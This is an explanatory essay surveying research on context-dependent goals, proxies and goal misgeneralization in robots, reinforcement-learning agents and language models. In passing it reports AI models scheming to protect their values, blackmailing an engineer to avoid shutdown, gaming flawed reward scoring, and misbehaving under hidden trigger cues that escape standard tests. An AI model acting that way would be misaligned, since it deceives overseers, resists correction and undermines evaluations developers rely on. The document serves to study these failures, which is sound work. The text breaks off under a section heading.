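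Suppose two robots clean kitchens and studies, and the base objective counts the pieces of litter they remove from the floor. In training, bottle caps and other litter lie on the kitchen floors, only paper lies on the study floors, and the doors between rooms are shut. Both robots value each piece of floor litter at 1. The all-rooms robot also places an additional value of 2 on every bottle cap it collects, wherever the cap is. The kitchen-only robot has the same extra goal, but only while it is in a kitchen. Since every cap in training lies on a kitchen floor, both robots pick up the caps first and the other litter afterwards, and both get the maximum score on the base objective.

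Each robot now gets five minutes in a room with five pieces of paper on the floor. Collecting any item takes a minute.

| New situation | All-rooms robot | Kitchen-only robot |
|---|---|---|
| Study with five caps displayed on a shelf | Takes the caps and removes no litter | Removes all five pieces of litter |
| Kitchen with five caps displayed on a shelf | Takes the caps and removes no litter | Takes the caps and removes no litter |
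| Study without caps, one minute's walk from a kitchen with a display | Walks to the kitchen, takes four caps and removes no litter | Removes all five pieces of litter |

In the last row, four caps are worth 8 to the all-rooms robot and five pieces of paper are worth 5, so it leaves. The kitchen-only robot scores its plans with the weights that apply where it is now, so caps it could collect later add nothing to a plan's score.

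A third robot that always valued "caps collected in kitchens" would ignore the shelf in the study, like the kitchen-only robot, but walk to the kitchen, like the all-rooms robot. So moving the caps into a study is not enough to show that a goal is context-dependent. The tester also has to check whether the robot plans for the goal while outside the goal's usual context. Experiments that compare regions can help with this check.

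Real models present the same ambiguity. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, Claude 3 Opus sometimes schemes to protect values related to animal welfare in conversations about animals, and values related to harmlessness in certain other conversations. This behavior could reflect two context-dependent goals, or a model that always cares about both and acts on whichever is at stake.

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue about advanced AI, one participant also uses "context-dependent goal" for a goal that explains some of a system's choices but not others. For example, an AI doing research might choose experiments because they advance its project, yet never consider breaking into a server for more computing power, although that would advance the project too. This AI keeps the same goal but considers only some of the ways to achieve it, whereas the kitchen-only robot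 loses its goal when it leaves the kitchen.

### How training selects a mixture

The behavioral selection model explains how such mixtures could arise. In this model, a "cognitive pattern" is any computation inside the system that influences its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot grab rubbish when rubbish is in view. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would substantially change the probabilities of the system's actions across many contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that precede high reward, along with the patterns that favoured them. A pattern therefore gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to select it.

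In this model, a motive is a pattern that pushes the network toward actions expected to bring about some outcome. The post uses motives to predict behaviour and does not claim that the network has separate parts for beliefs and desires.

Its main example is a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a score from a reward model, a second network trained to rate answers. Splitting the tests into correct and faulty ones gives

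$$R = T_{\text{correct}} + T_{\text{faulty}} + M$$

An agent that cares only about R maximizes this sum. An agent that has never represented reward, but cares equally about correct tests, faulty tests and the reward model's score, chooses the same actions and earns the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call the second kind of agent an optimal kludge. If it lacked the motive to pass faulty tests, it would lose reward whenever they appeared, and training would tend to correct this. The developers presumably wanted only correct code, so the base objective itself is flawed (a failure of outer alignment), but the example also shows how a wanted goal can persist alongside unwanted ones. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a less influential set of unintended motives could "fill in the suboptimal cracks" in behaviour that the intended motive mostly controls.

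How well a proxy fits training can also change as the system becomes more capable. An agent motivated to increase the reward number stored in a log file performs well in training as long as passing tests is its best way to raise that number. Once the agent learns to edit the file directly, this motive no longer helps it perform well in training.

Besides kludges, the post describes two other kinds of system whose motives can fit training as well as possible. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something similarly close to being selected. A schemer, like a deceptively aligned system, performs well in training to gain influence that it can later use for its own goal. Behaviour in training does not distinguish between these motives, so the outcome also depends on what the post calls implicit priors. A single goal may take fewer parameters to represent, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers,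 while habits tied to a context may run faster, which favours kludges. Training can also miss the best fit because it never explores some rewarding behaviour. In a toy model from Geodesic, an AI safety research group, the solution that training reaches can depend on which strategies the system tries first.

### Whether varied training favours general motives

A kludge performs badly in a new training environment for which the system has no tailored motive. If the system still knows which actions would earn reward there, any pull towards those actions comes from a more general motive, which training then strengthens. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 follow-up to the behavioral selection model, adds that a motive that applies everywhere has more opportunities to be reinforced. But it also says that real systems will probably have impure versions of the motives it describes.

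*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this argument into a toy mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about how the task is rewarded or relies on a local habit. It has a separate skill level for each route, which improves faster the more it uses that route, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. With enough environments, reasoning about reward comes to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes. When initial rarity and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line.

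The result holds only if reasoning about reward gives better performance on average at the start and transfers between environments at least as well as local habits do. The model also assumes that getting better at a local habit does not improve reasoning about reward, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter suggested that if reasoning about reward always relies on local skill, it may not be worth learning. The post proposes experiments to test its equations but reports none.

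Varied training may also not be varied enough. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each would be enough for a model to do well in training.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with flawed automatic scoring. Some earlier studies had first taught their models about such flaws through written documents. Yudelson and Ivanov skipped this step, so the models had to discover the flaws during reinforcement learning.

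Both models learned to exploit the scoring, and on new tasks they also did so more often than the untrained versions. The exploitation was strongest on tasks that resembled training or had an obvious scoring rule, and weaker outside programming. In unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first approach they generated and then stopped. On questions about character and values, undesirable answers stayed at around 1%, and tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users showed almost no change. Partway through training, adding a forceful instruction not to exploit the tasks reduced the behaviour only briefly, and it didn't produce broader misalignment either.

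Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of strategies and "some light drive" to use them, but no general drive for reward. They argue that a general drive should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed. This counts against a simple prediction that training on varied tasks produces a general motive, at least at the scale of their training.

It is weaker evidence that the drive itself is context-dependent. In one unfamiliar task, the models seldom looked for a flaw, but they used it successfully the few times they found it. A model that always had the drive but was bad at finding opportunities would behave in much the same way. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that limited capability may explain part of the pattern, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent drive. Nearly all their tasks also involved software, so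 they were less varied than their number suggests.

### Reflection and the order in which goals develop

Mallen later clarified that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might be the main cause of an AI's motives. A system that can examine its own goals might reject some, or merge several into one, for reasons unrelated to reward. Mallen also expects motives to keep changing after release if systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate with each other. A mixture of goals measured at the end of training may therefore not last.

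*Context-dependent consequentialism* presents a disagreement between its participants about whether a highly capable system would keep its goals in separate compartments. One argues that a system able to do original research must have learned, in thousands of settings, to notice what it doesn't know and find it out. This habit widens the range of things it can plan about, so its planning is unlikely to stay within one domain. The other replies that a system can know about many domains without planning across them. It could choose chess moves by looking ahead and jokes by repeating ones it has heard, and it could become more capable by combining better habits instead of searching more widely.

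They disagree mainly about how far original research departs from the training data. The first participant claims that any new six-month project includes more than ten steps that are less familiar than acquiring unauthorized computing power. If so, a system that can manage the research should also be able to generalize to the theft. The second has no refutation but isn't convinced that an intuitive sense of "unfamiliar" matches how training generalizes. Either way, the argument is stronger about how a system pursues a goal than about which goals it has, because a system could use everything it knows to plan for a goal that it holds only in some contexts.

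*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* conjectures that systems start with proxies and may later become more robustly aligned. The conjecture is based on the order in which training can build a system's components. To pursue a proxy, a system has to model how its actions affect that proxy. To pursue the base objective by means of the proxy, it also has to model how the proxy affects the base objective, and this second model is useless without the first. In the weighted sum, weight would start on the proxies and might later move to G₀.

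The argument assumes that a system's computation divides neatly into such components. It is also less certain that the system will move to G₀ than that proxies will appear early, because training pushes the system towards G₀ only if some tasks distinguish G₀ from the proxies.

### Whether a mixture is one objective

Every mixture of goals is formally one objective, because a weighted sum of functions is a function, even if the weights change with the situation. But this means little, because every policy fits some reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations illustrate. The behavioral selection model is just as flexible. According to a footnote, it can describe any AI as a collection of motives, one for each context, each aimed at the action the AI takes in that context.

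Predictive usefulness is a more demanding criterion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. For a utility function U and a single decision with k options, the goal-directedness of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\pi'(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{k}\right]$$

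For each level of success at U that an agent could reach, the set Π_U contains the most random policy that reaches it. The measure is how much better than random guessing these policies can predict the agent's actions, using whichever policy predicts them best.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score for the goal of getting cheese is 0.19. If it always moves towards the cheese, its score is 0.69, the maximum for two options. The measure doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69 unless the investigator added a minus sign.

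To extend the example to mixtures, suppose that the mouse always moves towards the cheese in blue rooms and away from it in red rooms, and that the two colours are equally common. The mouse scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because that goal predicts its movements no better than a coin toss. It scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese in blue rooms and avoiding it in red ones, so by this measure the context-dependent description is clearly better.

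However, a table listing the mouse's move in each of 100 rooms would also score 0.69 if the investigator allowed it as a utility function, so accuracy alone does not exclude trivial descriptions. The colour rule is better because it has two entries instead of a hundred and also predicts the move in a 101st room. The useful criterion is therefore predictive economy, meaning that a mixture counts as one objective to the extent that a few goals, with a few conditions for switching between them, predict choices in situations that were not used to fit the description. Two descriptions can meet this criterion equally well.

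Suppose someone carries the kitchen-only robot, its bin full of caps, into a study. It throws the caps out to make room for paper, even though it would work to collect the same caps again in the kitchen. The all-rooms robot would keep them, because in every room it values a cap more than a piece of paper. One short rule predicts the kitchen-only robot's behavior, but a person planning its work would find that it acts like two robots that undo each other's work.

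### Two goals in a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows how well a short description of a mixture of goals can account for a real network's behavior. The study examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned much the same reward.

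Mini and colleagues then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. They kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the corner area and the network had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to. Its three inputs were the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese.

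The improvement removes more than a third of the errors, which is decent evidence that the network's choice depends on the situation and isn't random. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the statistical model controlled for the number of steps. An agent that only weighed the cheese against the length of the walk should respond only to the number of steps, so this result favours a weight on cheese that rises when the cheese is visibly near. The network may instead perceive distant cheese less reliably, in which case the variation would be in its perception, not its goals.

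At one layer of the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, replacing these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place. Separately, subtracting the activity associated with the presence of cheese made the network less likely to go for the cheese. Adding activity associated with the corner made it more likely to go to the corner, and doing both at once produced both effects.

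This suggests that the two goals are at least partly separate inside the network. The separation isn't clean, because adding the cheese activity did not increase the network's attraction to the cheese, and subtracting the corner activity did not weaken its attraction to the corner. Still, the network seems to hold something close to the base objective alongside a proxy, so it would be incomplete to say that it wants only the cheese or only the corner.

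### Decomposing what training rewarded

The candidate goals of a language model are harder to list than "cheese" and "corner". *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method that searches for them. It uses copies of a model saved at successive points in alignment training, along with the reward for each answer. A second language model reads the answers whose rewards the current list of objectives explains badly, then proposes new objectives in plain English. The method picks the one that most reduces the error, checks that other models can score it consistently and that it follows a predictable trend over training, and repeats. The result is a short weighted sum of objectives.

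To test such a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the discovered sum. It earned over 90% as much true reward as a model trained on the true signal, both when they had built the reward from three known objectives and when they used existing reward models. In a human study, participants compared answers from several models and chose the one most similar to the original model's. They picked the model trained on the discovered sum 35.6% of the time, a modest advantage over the best alternative's 27.1%.

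In one run on a reward model intended to promote helpfulness, the method gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. Even a small weight on a proxy, like the last one, can do serious harm in some situations. Across 34 runs, the method found at least one misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, compared with 44.1% for a hand-written list of 15 objectives and 0% for asking a language model to suggest objectives.

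The 58.8% also means that repeated analyses of the same setup disagreed about whether it contained a misaligned objective. Different sums can evidently fit a reward about equally well, so the weights from one run are better treated as a hypothesis than as a measurement. The method also fits the reward, which belongs to the base objective. A model trained on that reward could have learned the same mixture or other motives that led to high-reward answers.

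## Finding where an objective agrees with training and where it departs

Many mixtures of goals can earn the same reward, so a tester must observe a system in situations where those mixtures would produce different actions to find out which one it has learned. The tester can then group situations into regions, such as one kind of task or prompt, and record for each region whether the system acts on the base objective, a particular proxy or neither.

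### A procedure for mapping regions

1. Name the candidate proxies, such as reaching the place where a reward usually lay. Each one has to be specific enough to predict an action.
2. Build distinguishing situations, in which the base objective and a candidate proxy recommend different actions. If there are several candidates, some situations should also separate them from each other.
3. Pair each distinguishing situation with a control that differs from it in one feature.
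4. Check that the system is still competent in the new situation.
5. Report the result for each region separately.

The control matters because a new situation usually changes several things at once. Suppose that a cleaning robot ignores the litter in a study and takes bottle caps from a shelf. Its objective may favor caps, or it may clear any shelf it can reach. A second room, with buttons of the same size on the same shelf, separates these explanations. If the robot leaves the buttons alone and picks up the litter, the caps made the difference. This result also shows that the robot can still clean such a room, which rules out a lack of ability.

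Reporting each region separately prevents the mix of tests from determining the result. If a robot never fails in kitchens and always fails in studies, a test with nine kitchens and one study gives a failure rate of 10%, while a test with equal numbers of each gives 50%. Anyone who later combines the regions into one score has to justify the weights.

### CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

The first experiments of this kind on deep reinforcement learning agents used small video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored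 it and went to the end of the level.

This result counts against "get the coin" as the agent's main goal, but it leaves at least two possible proxies, moving right and heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the wall permeable.

| Candidate objective | Coin next to the end wall | Coin elsewhere | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
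| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Passes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Went to the end | Usually went to the end | Passed through the wall |

The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and passed through it every time, so "move right" fits best. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

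Langosco and colleagues distinguished failures of capability from failures of the goal. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as incapable, and one that missed the coin but still reached the end as pursuing the wrong goal. Even an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one, so they estimated how often the agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The agent trained only with coins at the end of a level missed them less often than this, so the coin may have had some influence on its choices, although moving right dominated.

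They then varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at pursuing it in tests, and larger shares improved this further. The result was less encouraging in a maze experiment, where the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese. The experimenters gradually enlarged the corner area in which the cheese could appear. The mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly.

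In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether this is a departure depends on how the base objective values gems and red lines, which did not have to be specified for training. A region map needs a stated base objective for every region it covers, and writing one down can reveal that the developers had not decided what they wanted there.

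In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent learned a proxy, collecting keys, that stays partly useful. The agent collected keys in a maze, spent one key to open each chest, and earned a reward only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. In the 2019 classification, this is side-effect alignment, because collecting keys raises the number of chests the agent can open.

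The extra keys mostly slowed the agent down. But occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it had already collected, instead of opening the remaining chests. A tester who counted only opened chests could easily overlook the proxy in ordinary episodes, so it helps to record what else the agent pursued.

### How rare distinguishing situations can be in training

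Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise definition of a distinguishing situation. They call one complete layout of an environment a level, θ. Let R be the base objective, R̃ the proxy, and V the expected total reward that a policy π earns in the level, with later rewards counting for less. The level is non-distinguishing if

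$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If every policy that is best for the proxy in a level is also best for the base objective, training in that level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is "possibly C-distinguishing" if at least one policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the maximum on the base objective.

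The word "possibly" matters in testing because a mouse with the wrong objective can still do well by chance. Suppose two equally short routes lead to a corner, one of them has a piece of cheese on it, and eating the cheese does not end the episode. A mouse that cares only about the corner might take either route, and it gets full marks if it happens to pass the cheese. A better test is a maze in which every good route to the corner misses the cheese.

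The definition also explains why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough to remove a proxy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training. An agent that perfectly pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Practical training only gets within some small ε of the best average score, so it can settle on the proxy if α is no larger than ε. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, the agent's average loss there can exceed βC. For example, an agent could lose at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.5 in a deployment that consists entirely of distinguishing levels with C = 0.5.

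This argument shows only that the failure is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider minimax regret, which trains the agent to minimize its regret (the value it loses by the base objective) on the worst possible mix of levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any mix, including the one it meets in deployment. The guarantee covers only levels that the worst-case search could have chosen.

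They built three grid worlds to study this in practice. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

In the corner and keys-and-chests environments, standard training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, produced agents that pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least around 10% of training. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent this, and 2% had been enough in CoinRun, so no single share seems to be safe across environments.

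The regret-based methods use an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them more often. The simpler adversary only replays levels it has already sampled, while the more advanced ACCEL also edits them. Both need an estimate of the best possible score in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried using the agent's highest score so far on the level, and also tried calculating the true maximum with a graph algorithm.

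With 1% distinguishing levels, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese in the corner environment. ACCEL with exact maximum scores succeeded in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. When ACCEL used the highest score so far as a rougher estimate of the maximum, it did worse than standard training on keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance in a level with few chests, so this estimate led ACCEL to underestimate the agent's regret in the levels where the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

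Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared true return with proxy return to determine whether these failures came from pursuing a proxy. The standard agents earned high true return on non-distinguishing levels, so they could still solve mazes. On distinguishing levels their true return fell but their proxy return was high, which shows that they were reaching the corner or the dish competently. If both had been low, incompetence would have been the more likely explanation. Some test levels had no solution, so the realistic maximum was the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

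They also made something close to a literal region map by keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moving only the cheese, which gave 122 levels per agent. They coloured each square by the return the agent earned with the cheese there. Better training methods, or more distinguishing levels, enlarged the set of cheese positions the agent could handle. Agents in between found the cheese in some positions but not others, which a single score for "cheese away from the corner" would have concealed. Each map came from one trained agent, though, so its exact boundaries may be accidental.

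### Conditional misalignment in language models

The proxies a language model might have learned are harder to name than the corner of a maze, but matched prompts can serve the same purpose as matched mazes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used matched prompts to study emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to misbehave on unrelated topics. For example, models trained to write code with hidden security flaws had praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice.

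The misalignment rates in this study are the share of sampled answers that another language model judged misaligned. They don't directly measure departure from the base objective, because training rewarded the security flaws. In the mixtures described below, training rewarded harmless answers on the harmless examples and harmful answers on the bad examples, which covered one narrow kind of task. It didn't determine how the model should answer an ordinary question that resembles the bad examples, and a misaligned answer there departs from what the developers want.

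In the first experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on sets of recipes of which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions in a generic version and a sea-related version, and sampled 100 answers to each.

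When GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes was asked how to make a quick buck, it gave no misaligned answers, but adding "in the maritime industry" raised the rate to 4.3%. A question about guests for a seafood dinner party produced 1.4%, and one about boredom on a fishing trip produced 8.7%, again with 0% for the generic versions. None of these questions is about recipes, so the effect reached well beyond the behaviour in the training data. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, this model was as accurate as the original, so its general ability seemed intact, at least on questions unrelated to the sea.

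The boundary between regions was less clear for GPT-4.1. The main text reports 0% on generic questions for every mixture, but an appendix reports that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several generic questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. Some pairs also differ in more than one feature. For example, ruling the world is a different job from ruling "all fish and the world's oceans", so the pattern across the pairs is better evidence than any single pair.

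A second experiment mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. The cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) asking the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the cue's effect better than the one with fish.

| Model | No coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
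|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When the test included the coding prompt, a mixture with only 5% insecure code already produced misaligned answers. A tester who left the prompt out could hardly have distinguished a model trained on 90% insecure code from a harmless one. Most of the effect in GPT-4o appeared by 20% insecure code, and using more than four times as much raised its rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding prompt, so the prompt alone was not the cause.

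The region also extended beyond the one prompt. Putting a question inside a web application template raised the rate, and adding a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it by less. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern after training on insecure code and after training on bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

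Results on individual questions were less regular than the averages. On a question that offers the model a single wish, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding prompt fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code increased. On other questions, the rate peaked at intermediate shares or jumped once the share passed a threshold. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone who tested with only one such question could conclude that a model trained on less insecure code was more misaligned.

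### What later training leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether further training on good examples could repair emergent misalignment. They trained models entirely on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. After 10,000, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was close to zero without the coding prompt and 0.41% with it, about ten times as high. If the 0.41% pools the three training runs, it amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400.

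The repair removed most of the problem in both regions. A tester with a hundred samples would probably see none of what remained, and a count of zero never rules out a small rate. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers without the cue but still gave some with it. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained after about 43,000 harmless conversations.

Another approach changes how the training data present the bad behaviour. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Earlier tests had found no broad misalignment in models trained on it. Dubiński and colleagues used similar classroom language in their questions, and GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. They excluded incoherent answers, so confusion doesn't explain the result. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers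 to the same questions, which suggests that the insecure-code data caused the effect. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, so the classroom language did not reveal the same misalignment in both models.

In inoculation prompting, a related technique, the developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then removes it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original model nor models trained on secure code did this.

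The cues could be hard to anticipate. One dataset contained 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When the training prompts included an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" and an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the claim back. Results for the same prompt ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs, so findings about which prompts trigger the behavior in one model may not hold even for another model trained on the same data.

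Some forms of training narrowed these regions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had generated itself, its misalignment rate under the original instruction was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when another model had generated the answers. With the self-generated answers, two milder or opposite instructions produced no misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. These experiments used supervised training on small datasets, so they don't show how often the same thing happens in full reinforcement learning.

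According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned to exploit flawed rewards in a realistic reinforcement learning setup. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

### Training on a test and held-out audits

Anthropic found a similar gap between regions in its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools. This had worked for chat, but the models sometimes misbehaved when they acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

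Developers can try to fix a failure by training on the kinds of situations where it appears. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the test. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but the average misalignment rate on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also reasoned about ethics lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

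They then ran a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misalignment on this audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes the visible symptom, which makes the underlying problem harder for the developer to detect. On a region map, the tested region turns from red to green while the surrounding regions don't change.

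Training on a different dataset, in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, improved both results. With about a twenty-eighth as much data, it matched the best result on the original tests and produced the best overall score on the audit. For region mapping, the comparison supports keeping some regions out of both training and the choice of training methods, because improvement in those regions is much better evidence about the learned objective than improvement where the developer trained directly.

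The advice data may have generalized unusually well. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This December 2026 assessment is broader and more recent than the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, which used older models. Both findings can hold, because some training can carry over widely even if most does not. But a developer can't assume that a new intervention will generalize well.

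### Regions nobody thinks to test

A region map covers only the situations somebody thought to include. A tester who doesn't know what is in the bad training data is unlikely to guess that fish or Python strings matter, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that searching every possible cue is practical. They suggest either using tools that look for unintended behaviour based on the structure of the training data or making standard tests as broad as possible, though they are unsure how reliably broad tests would catch unknown cues. Kutasov and colleagues also write that a rate of 0% on their tests does not guarantee the same result in other situations.

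The adversary in the minimax-regret experiments is a partial answer because it does not require anyone to specify the proxy. It needs only a reliable reward in each level and a way to reach the levels that matter. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary prevented the failure only when its edits could create some. A comparable search over prompts would need a generator that sometimes produces the relevant cue and a judge that detects bad behaviour. It could find regions that a person would miss, but not any that the generator never reached.

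Even a complete list of regions would describe only behaviour. Lindsey expects that reading models' outputs may catch fewer problems as models complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and argues for monitoring their internal activity as well.

### A separate goal or a learned role

When a model behaves badly in one region, it may have a context-dependent goal, or it may be playing a character prompted by the context. Dubiński and colleagues favour the second description and use the term "conditional personas". In their experiments, the cue brought out harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception on many topics. No single aim obviously connects these, so a role seems to fit somewhat better than a goal. The case for a role is even clearer when a model gives Hitler's name as its own.

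Kutasov and colleagues found related evidence by changing only the AI's name in a test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. They suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned before safety training about how AIs behave in such stories. Adding fictional stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data reduced the misbehaviour, as this explanation predicts. But a goal that is active only under certain names would produce the same difference between names.

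The planning check described for the cap-collecting robots gives only a partial answer here. When the cue is absent, a model may still try to arrange for outcomes that it otherwise favours only when the cue is present. If it does, it probably has a goal that persists between regions. If it doesn't, the explanation could be either a role or a context-dependent goal.

The best way to test within a region depends on which explanation is correct. If the model has one unwanted goal there, the tester can concentrate on situations where that goal conflicts with the base objective. If it is instead playing a character, it may do anything that suits the character, including harm that serves no goal, so the tester should sample many unrelated topics with the same cue. For example, a tester who had seen only the poisoned recipes would have had no reason to ask GPT-4o about boredom.

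## Measuring the distance between two objectives

A map of regions shows where a learned objective departs from the base objective, but not by how much. To measure that, a tester needs a distance, a number that is zero when two objectives are equivalent and grows as they diverge. A distance makes sense only if both objectives score the same kind of thing, which they don't under the original definitions.

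### Whether the two objectives can be compared

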